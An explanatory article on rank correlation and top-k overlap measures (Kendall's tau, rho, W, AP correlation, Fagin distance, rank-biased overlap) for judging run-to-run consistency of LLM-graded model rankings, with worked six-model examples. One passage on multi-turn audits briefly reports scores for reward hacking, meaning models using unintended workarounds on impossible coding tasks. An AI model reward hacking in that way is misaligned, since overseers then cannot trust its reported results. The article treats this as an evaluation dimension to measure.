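# Rank correlation and top-k overlap as measures of run-to-run consistency in model rankings graded by LLMs

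## How a model ranking is produced and what can change between runs

Developers and researchers often compare AI language models by running them on the same evaluation and ranking them by score. A safety evaluation, for instance, might measure how often each model writes something harmful when a user asks for it. It is impractical for people to read many thousands of responses, so another language model usually scores them. This model is the LLM grader, which many papers call a judge.

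When someone repeats such an evaluation, the scores change slightly, and sometimes the order of the models does too. A run is one complete execution of the evaluation, or of its grading step, under a fixed configuration, and run-to-run consistency is the degree to which two runs give the same result. Evaluators tend to summarize the change in order with a single number. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, compares the number of pairs of models that two rankings place in the same order with the number they place in opposite orders. Top-k overlap is the share of the top k models in one ranking that are also in the top k of the other. Rank-biased overlap averages that share over every depth of the list, with most of the weight near the top. Several of these measures come from research on search engines, which rank documents. Their interpretation for a ranking of AI models depends on what could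 change between the two runs.

### From prompts to a ranking

A simple safety test starts with a set of prompts. Commonly used datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful requests, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). Each model under test responds to every prompt, and one prompt paired with one model's response is called an item. The grader reads each item and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. A model's score is its share of unsafe verdicts, and sorting the models by score gives the ranking.

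Other evaluations follow the same steps with a different kind of verdict. In Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from a public chat site, the grader compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. A win counts as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0, and the average is the model's win rate. In SimpleAudit, a tool that Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) present in *When No Benchmark Exists*, the grader assigns each conversation a severity from 0 (the worst failure) to 4. For N scenarios with severities s, the score is 100 × (sum of s) / (4N), which ranges from 0 to 100. They report the share of zeros separately because a good average can hide a few severe failures.

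Sorting throws information away. Two models 0.2 points apart and two models 15 points apart both end up one place apart.

### Where chance enters

The prompts represent a much larger population of requests, and another equally good set would have given somewhat different scores, an uncertainty called prompt sampling. Beyer and colleagues calculate that an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts has an estimated success rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points and a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. This uncertainty exists even if the models always give the same answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two such models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one scoring 50 and the other 52. The standard deviation of such a score over fresh sets of questions is 5, so the two-point lead is very little evidence of which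 model is better.

Responses can change between runs because a language model normally picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. Evaluators control how much the choice varies with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely piece. Most research on attacks against safety-trained models uses that setting. Beyer and colleagues criticise this because deployed chatbots sample their text at random, and a model that looks safe at temperature zero may still write harmful text a fair share of the time when it samples. Different responses can still receive the same scores. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), a study of the software that serves language models, restarting the software and resending the same requests changed 24.56% of the generated texts but only 1.38% of the grades. The grader was an ordinary deterministic program, and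 rescoring stored outputs changed none of 10,140 rows.

An LLM grader's verdicts can vary when it reads the same input again, even at temperature zero, probably because of how cloud servers batch and route requests. This variation is called grader noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the same stored responses ten times, and on average two runs disagreed on about 5% of the Arena-Hard verdicts. The rate depends heavily on the material. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that an unchanged rerun altered 21.2% of the prompt-level outcomes for two models whose published comparison is near 50%.

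Multi-turn audits, in which another language model (the auditor) plays the user, add a fourth source of random variation. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, the auditor receives a short seed instruction, invents a scenario to fit it and converses with the model under test. A grader then scores the transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) limited these conversations to 30 turns in its experiments. Because each message responds to the previous one, a small early difference can lead to quite different conversations in two audits of the same model.

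Deliberate changes to the auditor show most clearly how much it affects scores. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor transcripts of the tested model's work on a related benchmark. In one pairing of auditor and tested model, the average score for reward hacking (using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks) rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. Gautam and colleagues swapped auditors and graders of several sizes and used partial eta-squared to estimate how strongly each component was associated with the score. The values were 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the grader. These values need not add up to one, and the data could not separate the auditor's contribution from the grader's. Both experiments altered the configuration, so neither measures chance variation between runs. Gautam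 and colleagues also found that, with everything fixed, a safety-trained model's score on a scenario in one run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, which is a better measure of that variation.

### What each kind of repeat redraws

A repeat can reveal only the chance that it draws afresh. "We ran it again" may describe any of the following.

| Repeat | Prompts or scenarios | Auditor's messages | Responses | Verdicts |
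|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grade stored responses | same | same | same | new |
| Regenerate responses to fixed prompts | same | no auditor | new | new |
| Rerun a multi-turn audit | same | new | new | new |
| Draw new prompts or scenarios | new | new, if there is an auditor | new | new |

Ayyagari re-graded the same responses to isolate variation from the grader, and notes that regenerating the responses, as is ordinary practice, would add more variation. For three models on the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), sampling new responses produced between 1.6 and 3.1 times as much variance as re-grading. If the two variances add, re-grading alone would have shown between a quarter and two fifths of the run-to-run variance. That estimate is based on three responses per model and one panel of graders, and the benchmark's developers expect the ratio to differ in other settings.

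Audits need the most complete repeat because the auditor's messages can change between runs, as well as the responses and verdicts. *AuditBench* (2026) ran each of Petri's 106 default scenarios three times per model with different random seeds, which yielded about 318 transcripts for each model. Each run generated new messages, responses and verdicts but used the same scenarios, so the 318 transcripts are still a sample of 106 situations.

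Rerunning a fixed set of prompts, however many times, cannot show how much results vary with the choice of prompts. Wang explains this with the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a model's result on a question into the variance of its average result between questions and the average variance of its results within a question. Rerunning the same questions reveals only the variance within questions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) applies the idea to two graders that each choose response A half the time. One chooses at random, which repeating a prompt reveals, while the other's choice depends on the prompt, which only changing the prompt reveals.

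Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, put these pieces into one formula for a test without an auditor. With n prompts, m responses per prompt and K graders per response,

variance of the average score = P/n + R/(n·m) + E/(n·m·K) + G.

P is the variance between prompts, and R is the variance between responses to the same prompt. E is a residual that includes grader noise. G comes from the choice of graders, since some are more lenient than others. Adding prompts shrinks every term except G. G shrinks only when more graders from the panel score each response, and it reaches zero when the whole panel does.

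In their estimates for one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on the 80 questions of the MT-Bench benchmark, the grader term makes up nearly all of the sum. With one response per question and one grader drawn from a panel of five, the prompt term is about 0.019, the response term 0.003, the residual 0.019 and the grader term 0.947. Regenerating the responses and grading them again with the same grader would capture at most the variation in the response term and the residual, about 2% of the total. The scores would look very steady even though nearly all of the uncertainty, which comes from the choice of grader, would remain.

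### Consistency and correctness

A grader can therefore be consistent and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the extreme case of a grader that always prefers the response in position A, which would agree with itself perfectly regardless of the responses' content. Two of the graders it tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability (agreement with their own earlier verdicts) above 0.95 but tended to favour one position. Each pair of responses appeared in both orders, so an unbiased grader would favour each position half the time, but the favoured position won about 69% of the comparisons with Qwen and 63% with Gemini. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that its two small graders repeated their own scores exactly 97.3% and 92.3% of the time, and measures their agreement with human raters separately.

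The effect of grader error on a ranking depends on whether the error falls equally on all models. If a grader misses half of every model's unsafe responses, every score is half what it should be, but the order is still right. If it misses half of the unsafe responses from only one model, whose true rate is 9.4%, that model scores 4.7% and ranks ahead of a rival at 9.0% in nearly every run.

Lopsided errors like this are plausible in safety work. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 graders and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%, so a model that often apologises may rank higher than it should. Beyer and colleagues compared two graders on more than five million responses and found biases of up to 24% that depended on the model being tested. Using several graders helps where their errors differ, but it doesn't reduce an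 error they all share. In the formula above, a shared error is part of the average score, and Zhu and colleagues say that only a comparison with human or expert ratings could correct it.

Inconsistency between runs does not prove that a ranking is wrong. If a grader makes random errors equally often on every model, its verdicts will change from run to run, but it will still put the models in the right order on average.

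### Six models and three swaps

Suppose an evaluation ranks six models, safest first, by the share of their responses that are unsafe.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True unsafe-response rate | 4.0% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 9.4% | 15% | 30% |

Each measured score has independent run-to-run noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The first run happens to return the true order, A B C D E F. The table shows three possible results of a second run, each differing from the first by a swap of two adjacent models.

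| Swap | Order in the second run | True gap, in percentage points | Chance that a given run reverses the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | B A C D E F | 0.2 | 39% |
| C/D | A B D C E F | 0.4 | 29% |
| E/F | A B C D F E | 15 | practically zero |

The last column follows from the noise in the scores. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71 points. The true scores of A and B differ by less than a third of that, and those of C and D by a little over half. Both pairs are near-ties, which the evaluation can't order reliably. Even if nothing changed, two runs of this evaluation would disagree about the order of A and B almost half the time and would agree on the complete order of all six models in fewer than a third of cases.

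Ayyagari found a pair much like A and B among real models. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, and their order reversed in four of ten gradings of the same responses.

The scores of E and F, by contrast, lie about 21 standard deviations apart, so noise of this size will not reverse them. If a second run did put F ahead of E, somebody should look for a cause, perhaps an updated model, a different grader or a fault in the scoring script. A user who picked F over E because of that run would get 150 more unsafe responses per thousand, compared with two more for a user who picked B over A.

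The noise in the example is mild. It includes only the variation between reruns on the same prompts, and it is the same for all six models, which is rarely true of real noise. Under Beyer and colleagues' binomial model, sampling 150 prompts would by itself produce a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points in a measured rate whose true value is 4%. That is eight times the gap between A and B. Kendall's tau is still the same for all three second runs, and rank-biased overlap is lowest for the A/B swap.

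## Rank correlation over the whole list

Kendall's tau is the same for all three swaps because each one reverses a single pair of models. Spearman's rho, the other widely used rank correlation, is also the same for all three because it depends on how many places each model moves. AP correlation, a variant of tau from search evaluation, differs between the swaps because it gives more weight to the top of the list.

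### Kendall's tau

A pair of models is concordant if both runs put the two in the same order and discordant if the runs put them in opposite orders. A list of n models contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if there are no ties,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Tau is therefore the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average when the two orders are unrelated. Kendall proposed the coefficient in *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938) and gave the distribution of its values when one ranking is compared with every possible ranking of the same objects.

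Six models make 15 pairs. After any one of the three swaps, 14 pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.867. The number of discordant pairs is also the fewest swaps between neighbours needed to turn one order into the other.

If p is the probability that the two runs agree on the order of a randomly chosen pair, then tau = 2p − 1 (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008, *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*). Here p is 14/15, or 93.3%. Some papers report p itself as tau, which then runs from 0 to 1. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany, 2012) uses this version to work out what tau should be under a given amount of noise. On that scale the same two runs would get 0.933 instead of 0.867, so it is worth checking the definition before comparing values from different papers.

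### Spearman's rho

Charles Spearman's coefficient, which dates from 1904, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the models' positions in one run and their positions in the other. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places a model moves between the runs. A swap of neighbours moves two models by one place each, so the sum of d² is 2. With six models, rho is 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. A rho of 0.94 and a tau of 0.87 can thus describe exactly the same disagreement.

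Rho squares the moves, so one long jump lowers it more than several short ones. Suppose D jumps from fourth place to first, giving D A B C E F in the second run. Three pairs are now discordant and tau is 0.6. Tau is also 0.6 if all three swaps happen at once, giving B A D C F E. Rho is 0.657 for the jump and 0.829 for the three swaps. A long jump is often more suspicious, since near-ties mostly produce short moves. In this example, though, noise could explain neither order, because the second one includes the swap of E and F. Rho doesn't reflect that, since it uses only positions and not scores.

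### Short lists

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of n models lowers tau by 4/(n(n − 1)), which is a large drop when n is small. Many comparisons of AI models involve ten models or fewer.

| Models | Pairs | Cost of one swap in tau | Tau after one swap | Rho after one swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.133 | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.044 | 0.956 | 0.988 |
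| 20 | 190 | 0.011 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

Abdi (2007), in *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, lists tau for all 24 possible orders of four items. Tau takes only seven different values, spaced a third apart. With six models, it has 16 possible values, and the highest below 1 is 0.867. Search researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent when tau is at least 0.9. Two rankings of six models reach that threshold only if they are identical, while rankings of ten models can reach it with two discordant pairs.

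A tau of 0.867 could mean one discordant pair among six models or three among ten. Evaluators who report tau for a short list should therefore report the number of models and, ideally, name the pairs that changed order.

Significance tests don't help much here, because the usual test for tau has the null hypothesis that the two rankings are unrelated, which was never plausible for two runs of the same evaluation. With six models, swapping one adjacent pair gives a tau of 0.867, exactly the 1% threshold in Abdi's table of critical values. Only six of the 720 possible orders are within one such swap of a given order (the order itself and five others), so two unrelated rankings would be this similar less than 1% of the time. Even so, a significant tau is little help in judging whether the remaining disagreement is small enough to ignore.

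### Ties

Exact ties are common when scores are counts. On 150 prompts, six unsafe responses give a rate of 4.0% and seven give 4.7%, so models A and B, with true rates of 4.0% and 4.2%, could easily get the same score.

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The original formula, now known as tau-a, still includes it in the denominator, which means that tau-a can't reach 1 even when two runs have identical scores. Kendall returned to the problem in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems* (1945). The corrected version, tau-b, divides by the number of pairs that are not tied:

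tau-b = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √(U₁ × U₂),

where U₁ is the number of untied pairs in the first run and U₂ the number in the second. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, shows that this has the same form as cosine similarity. Each run becomes a list of +1, 0 and −1, one entry per pair, according to which model scored higher or whether they tied. Tau-b is the product of the two lists, summed over the pairs and divided by their lengths as vectors. If there are no ties, both U₁ and U₂ equal n(n − 1)/2 and tau-b is the same as tau, so it is 0.867 for each of the three swaps.

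Suppose the first run gives the order A B C D E F and the second gives the same order except that A and B tie. Of the 15 pairs, 14 are concordant and none are discordant. Tau-a is 14/15 = 0.933, and tau-b is 14/√(15 × 14) = 0.966. If A and B tie in both runs, tau-a is still 0.933 but tau-b is 1.

The usual practice for rho is to give tied models the average of the places they share, here 1.5 each, and compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks directly, because the short formula is wrong when there are ties. With the tie in the second run only, rho is 0.986.

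Some scripts break ties arbitrarily, for instance by listing tied models alphabetically, which can distort the correlation. If A and B tie in the second run, listing A first makes the runs look identical, while listing B first lowers tau to 0.867, even though the evaluation found no difference between them in that run. Arbitrary tie-breaking can affect most of a ranking. In Vigna's data on links between English Wikipedia pages, 99.95% of pages have the same number of incoming links as some other page, so a ranking by that number consists largely of ties.

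Tau-b corrects only for exact ties. It treats a near-tie, such as 4.0% against 4.2%, as fully ordered.

### More than two runs

Ten runs of an evaluation give 45 pairs of runs to compare. One can calculate rho or tau for every pair and average the results. Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, summarizes all the runs in one step. For each model, add up its positions over the p runs, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. If there are no ties,

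W = 12S / (p²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 when all runs agree, which spreads the totals as far apart as possible, and 0 when the runs disagree so much that every model gets the same total. *Species Associations* (Legendre, 2005) gives a denominator corrected for ties, p²(n³ − n) − pT, where T is the sum of t³ − t over every group of t tied models in every run.

The first run of the example and the three possible second runs make four runs. The rank totals for A to F are 5, 7, 13, 15, 21 and 23, with a mean of 14. The squared deviations from that mean sum to S = 262, so W = 12 × 262 / (16 × 210) = 0.936.

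W contains the same information as the average Spearman correlation between pairs of runs. If that average is r, Legendre gives the relation as

W = ((p − 1)r + 1) / p.

In the example, the first run has a rho of 0.943 with each of the other three. Those three differ from one another by two swaps, so each pair of them has a rho of 0.886. The average over all pairs is 0.914, which gives W = (3 × 0.914 + 1)/4 = 0.936, as before. For two runs the relation reduces to W = (rho + 1)/2, so the first run and any one of the others have a W of 0.971.

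The formula also shows why W is awkward for comparing evaluations with different numbers of runs. W is about 0.5 for two unrelated rankings and about 0.1 for ten. An average rho of 0.8 corresponds to a W of 0.90 with two runs but 0.82 with ten. The average rho is the better number to report because its meaning doesn't depend on the number of runs.

The significance test for W has the same drawback as the test for tau, because its null hypothesis is that the runs produced independent rankings. Legendre also found in simulations that the classical chi-square version is too conservative when there are few rankings, and that a permutation test, which shuffles each ranking at random many times, has the correct error rate.

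### AP correlation

Tau, rho and W treat the top and the bottom of a list alike. Search researchers found this unsatisfactory because they mostly want to identify the best systems. Yilmaz and colleagues give the example of eight search systems whose correct order is 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8. One evaluation method ranks them 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 and another ranks them 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6. Each puts five of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, so tau is 0.643 for both, although only the second method ranks the best four systems correctly.

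Tau can be just as misleading on real data. Yilmaz and colleagues studied entries to TREC, a series of conferences that compares search systems on shared test collections. They scored the systems using only the relevance judgments for documents that one entry had retrieved. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.954 with the official one, but its top system was officially 11th. In Vigna's Wikipedia data, closeness and harmonic centrality, two measures of how central a page is, had a tau of 0.92 but shared none of their top 20 pages. The two measures agreed almost perfectly on most of the network, and a long list has so many pairs lower down that the top hardly affects tau.

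Yilmaz and colleagues named their alternative, AP correlation, after average precision, a standard score for search results. To calculate average precision, one finds, at each relevant document in a list of results, the share of documents down to that point that are relevant, then averages these shares. AP correlation applies the same idea to pairs of models.

One of the two rankings serves as the reference. In the other, the model at position i has i − 1 models above it. Let cᵢ be the number of these that the reference also places above it. The share of correct placements at position i is then cᵢ/(i − 1). The model in first place has nothing above it, so the average is over the remaining n − 1 positions:

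p′ = (1/(n − 1)) × sum of cᵢ/(i − 1), for i from 2 to n.

AP correlation is 2p′ − 1, so it ranges from −1 to 1, like tau. The table shows the calculation for the three swaps, with the first run, A B C D E F, as the reference.

| Second run | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 | Average (p′) | AP correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A C D E F | 0/1 | 2/2 | 3/3 | 4/4 | 5/5 | 0.800 | 0.60 |
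| A B D C E F | 1/1 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 4/4 | 5/5 | 0.933 | 0.867 |
| A B C D F E | 1/1 | 2/2 | 3/3 | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0.960 | 0.92 |

The weighting comes from averaging position by position. Tau pools all 15 pairs, five of which belong to the last position and one to the second, so the last counts five times as much. AP correlation gives each position from second to last a fifth of the total, so a single error loses that whole fifth in second place but only a twenty-fifth of the total in last place. For the two eight-system rankings above, AP correlation is 0.24 and 0.77.

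In the six-model example, AP correlation gives the heaviest penalty to the swap of A and B, the near-tie that matters least to users, and the lightest to the swap of E and F. This depends on which end of the list counts as the top. If the evaluation ranked the least safe model first, AP correlation would be 0.60 for the E/F swap and 0.92 for the A/B swap, while tau, rho and W would not change. A safety team that mainly wants to find the worst models should rank the least safe first before using a top-weighted measure.

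Yilmaz and colleagues suggest reading AP correlation alongside tau. They prove that the two are equal on average if a model at any position has the same chance of being in the wrong order with a model above it. More errors near the top make AP correlation lower than tau, and more errors near the bottom make it higher. But run-to-run noise doesn't fit the equal-chance assumption well, because it mostly reverses neighbours with similar scores. If a single swap of neighbours were equally likely at each of the five possible places in a six-model list, AP correlation would average 0.817, compared with 0.867 for tau. An AP correlation somewhat below tau is therefore weak evidence that the top of a ranking is especially unstable.

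AP correlation is asymmetric because it takes the weights from positions in one ranking and the correct order from the other. This makes no difference for a single swap of neighbours, but it does for longer moves. The run in which D jumps to first place, D A B C E F, is an example. With the first run as the reference, A, B and C each have D wrongly above them, so the three errors fall at positions 2, 3 and 4, and AP correlation is 0.27. If the two runs change roles, D has A, B and C wrongly above it, so all three errors fall at position 4, and AP correlation is 0.60.

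The asymmetry is reasonable when there is more reason to trust one ranking than the other, such as when one is based on expert ratings. There is no such reason with two runs of the same LLM grader. For these cases, Yilmaz and colleagues define a symmetric version, the average of the two directions, which is 0.43 here.

AP correlation also assumes that there are no ties, a serious limitation for scores based on counts. Vigna's index multiplies each pair's contribution to tau-b by a weight, so it can favour the top of the list and still handle ties. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) describes one of the top-weighted forms of rho, which replaces position i with wⁱ and then takes the Pearson correlation. The user has to choose w, which is between 0 and 1, and a smaller w makes the result depend more on the first few places.

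## Top-k overlap and rank-biased overlap

Tau, rho and AP correlation compare two orderings of the same complete set of entries, which search engines rarely provide. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) mentions engines that return only 20 documents and TREC submissions that stop at 1,000 per query. Two engines also index different documents, so each list contains entries that the other lacks. Users also mostly look at the first few results. Search researchers therefore needed measures that could compare incomplete, partly overlapping lists and give more weight to the top results.

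Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, point out that someone comparing two web search engines cannot know the full set of documents, or even its size. There is often no agreed correct ranking either, so they wanted to compare the engines' result lists directly. Someone who repeats an LLM-graded evaluation also has two rankings and no correct one, but usually knows every model in both, so some of the techniques below are unnecessary.

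### Top-k overlap

Top-k overlap is the number of models that appear in the top k of both runs, divided by k. With the C/D swap, the top three are A, B and C in the first run and A, B and D in the second. They share two models, so the overlap is 2/3.

The Jaccard form divides by the number of different models in the two lists combined:

Jaccard = X / (2k − X).

For the C/D swap, the Jaccard index is 2/4, or 1/2. For a given k, X determines both measures, so Jaccard adds no information. Jaccard is lower unless the lists share everything or nothing, so a reader who doesn't know which measure a paper uses could easily mistake 1/2 for a worse result than 2/3.

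The choice of k matters more. A swap of neighbours changes the overlap only if it crosses the cutoff.

| Swap | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C/D | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E/F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 1 |

An evaluator who reports only top-three overlap would see a change after the C/D swap and perfect agreement after the other two. The overlap changes because the cutoff falls between C and D, even though they are nearly tied. The much more serious E/F swap happens below the cutoff, so the evaluator would miss it.

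Chance agreement also depends on k, so an overlap is hard to interpret without both k and the number of models, n. The average top-k overlap of two unrelated rankings is k/n, which is 0.5 for the top three of six models and 0.15 for the top three of twenty. Any two top-five lists drawn from the same six models share at least four models, so their overlap is at least 0.8.

Fagin and colleagues reject set overlap because it ignores order within the list, so a top ten and its exact reverse count as identical. They also tested how well each of nine measures predicts the others, using random top-ten lists drawn from 20 entries. They scored the remaining uncertainty from 0, where one value fixes the other, to 2, the maximum. Uncertainty about the other measures was 0.99 to 1.47 when set overlap was known, whereas uncertainty about set overlap was only 0.36 to 0.58 when any one of the others was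 known. Set overlap takes very few distinct values, which is an even bigger problem for a top three than for a top ten.

### Average overlap

A simple fix is to average the overlap at every depth from 1 to k, a measure called average overlap. After the C/D swap, the average overlap for the top three is (1 + 1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.889. Over all six depths, it is 0.833 for the A/B swap, 0.944 for C/D and 0.967 for E/F.

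Average overlap is top-weighted even though every depth counts equally, because the model in first place is compared at all k depths and the model in place k only at depth k. Swapping A and B also removes all of the overlap at depth 1, while swapping E and F removes only a fifth of the overlap at depth 5.

Fagin and colleagues define the intersection metric as one minus average overlap. They note that any other positive weights on the overlap at each depth would also give a metric if they add up to one. A metric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two lists is never longer than the distance through a third. Rank-biased overlap uses the same idea with weights that shrink geometrically and never reach zero, so it needs no cutoff.

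### The Fagin distance

Fagin and colleagues also adapted Kendall's tau to top-k lists. They count the discordant pairs among all models that appear in at least one of the two lists. The difficulty is that a top-k list shows the order of some pairs only indirectly, and of others not at all.

| Where the two models appear | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Both models are in both lists | 0 if the order is the same, 1 if it is reversed |
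| Both are in one list, and only one of them is in the other | 0 if the model that is in both lists ranks higher where both appear, otherwise 1 |
| One model is only in the first list, the other only in the second | 1 |
| Both are in one list and neither is in the other | q |

In the second row, the order of the two models is known in both runs because a model in the top k must rank above any model outside it. If the second run's top three contains A but not C, the second run ranked A above C. By the same reasoning, the two runs must disagree in the third row. Only the last row needs a guess, because a top-k list doesn't show the order of two models that are both missing from it. The penalty q is between 0 and 1. Papers and software usually write it as p, which has a different meaning in rank-biased overlap.

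The top threes A B C and A B D contain four models and therefore six pairs. A/B adds 0 to the distance because both lists have the two models in the same order. A/C, B/C, A/D and B/D fall under the second row and also add 0, because the model in both lists ranks higher. C/D adds 1 because each list has only one of the two. The distance is therefore 1 for any q. Two top threes with no models in common would be 9 + 6q apart, so with q = 0 the distance between A B C and A B D is 1/9 of the maximum.

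The value of q affects the distance only when at least two models drop out of the top k. Suppose the second run gives A D E B C F, so its top three is A D E. The pairs B/D, B/E, C/D and C/E each add 1 to the distance. B/C appears only in the first top-three list and D/E only in the second, so each adds q, and the distance is 4 + 2q.

With q = 0, the distance counts only disagreements that can be established from the top-k lists. Fagin and colleagues show that this equals the smallest number of discordant pairs in any two complete rankings consistent with the lists. With q = 1/2, it equals the average over all such rankings. Here the distance is 4 with q = 0 and 5 with q = 1/2. The full rankings have four discordant pairs, because B ranks above C and D ranks above E in both. An evaluator who has the complete rankings can count the discordant pairs directly and doesn't need q.

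There is some reason to prefer q = 0 for lists that really are cut off. Fagin and colleagues want the distance between a list and its reverse to be about half the distance between two disjoint lists. For top-ten lists, these distances are 45 and 100 + 90q, so the reverse is at 45% of the maximum if q = 0 but only 31% if q = 1/2. R Documentation's *Calculate modified Kendall's tau distance* says the TopKLists package for R also uses 0 by default, and warns of a "potential problem" with other values.

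The distance isn't a metric for any q, because it violates the triangle inequality. For the top-two lists A B, A C and C D, the distance is 1 from A B to A C and 2 from A C to C D, but 4 + 2q from A B to C D. This can happen because each comparison considers only the models on the two lists involved. Fagin and colleagues prove that the direct distance is at most a constant multiple of the sum of the intermediate distances, and that the constant doesn't depend on k. They also describe an earlier version, by Critchlow, that uses a fixed set of entries and is a metric. That version is better suited to repeated evaluations of a known set of models.

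Fagin and colleagues originally used the distance to compare the top 50 results of seven web search engines on 750 real queries, with q = 0 and the distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. AOL Search and MSN Search were competitors but only 0.279 apart, and both turned out to use data from a company called Inktomi. HotBot also used Inktomi but was 0.516 and 0.569 away from them, which suggested that it ranked the same material differently. AltaVista and HotBot were 0.938 apart.

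### Rank-biased overlap

In *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that may continue far beyond the part anyone has seen. They based it on a simple model of a reader who compares two lists from the top down. After each depth, the reader goes on to the next with probability p and stops with probability 1 − p. RBO is the average overlap at the depth where the reader stops.

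To stop at depth d, she must continue d − 1 times and then stop, which has probability (1 − p)pᵈ⁻¹. If O(d) is the overlap at depth d,

RBO = (1 − p) × sum of pᵈ⁻¹ × O(d), for d from 1 to infinity.

The weights add up to one, so RBO is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no items in common. Search researchers call p the reader's persistence or patience. On average, the reader stops at depth 1/(1 − p), which is 10 if p = 0.9 and 2 if p = 0.5.

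The sum is infinite, and real lists end. If the two lists are known only down to depth k, a first thought is to stop the sum there, but that is too pessimistic. Entries that the lists already share remain shared at every greater depth. If there are X of them at depth k, the overlap at a later depth d is at least X/d. The sum of pᵈ/d over all d is ln(1/(1 − p)), so the lowest possible value is

RBO_min = ((1 − p)/p) × [sum of pᵈ × O(d) + X × (ln(1/(1 − p)) − sum of pᵈ/d)],

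with both sums running from 1 to k. Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, give an equivalent closed form. For the highest possible value, they extend each list with the entries that only the other one has and assume perfect agreement from there on. The residual is the gap between the two bounds. Webber and colleagues designed the bounds so that seeing more of the lists can never lower the minimum or raise the maximum.

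People who want a single number usually report the extrapolated value, which assumes that the overlap at depth k continues forever:

RBO_ext = (1 − p) × [sum of pᵈ⁻¹ × O(d), for d from 1 to k] + pᵏ × O(k).

The top threes after the C/D swap have overlaps of 1, 1 and 2/3.

| p | Lower bound | Extrapolated | Upper bound | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.886 | 0.917 | 0.958 | 0.072 |
| 0.9 | 0.412 | 0.730 | 0.973 | 0.561 |

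At p = 0.9 the top three places give very little information, because the imagined reader usually goes well beyond them. The extrapolation is also wrong here because it assumes that a third of the entries will differ at every later depth, when in fact both lists include C and D from depth 4 onwards and agree completely there. Computed from all six places, the extrapolated value is 0.973, the same as the upper bound from the top three. An evaluator with complete rankings should therefore use every place in them, even if only the top three are of interest.

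The residual measures only how much the unseen part of the lists could change the rank-biased overlap. It does not measure noise in the scores, so two noisy rankings of the same six models can have a small residual or none.

### How p sets the weight of the first places

The weight of a place is larger than the weight of the depth with the same number. A model in first place counts towards the overlap at depth 1 and at every later depth, where it makes up a smaller and smaller part of the list. Adding these contributions gives the total weight of the first k places:

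Rank-biased overlap with persistence parameter p gives the first k ranks a share W(k) of the total weight, where W(k) = 1 − pᵏ + ((1 − p)/p) × k × (ln(1/(1 − p)) − sum of pⁱ/i, for i from 1 to k).

| p | First place | First 3 | First 5 | First 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 11% | 17% | 27% |

The table includes 0.99 because it is the default in PyTerrier, a Python library for search experiments, according to the library's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)* page. That value may be reasonable for lists of 1,000 documents, but for a list of ten models it puts nearly three quarters of the weight on ranks below tenth, which the list doesn't have.

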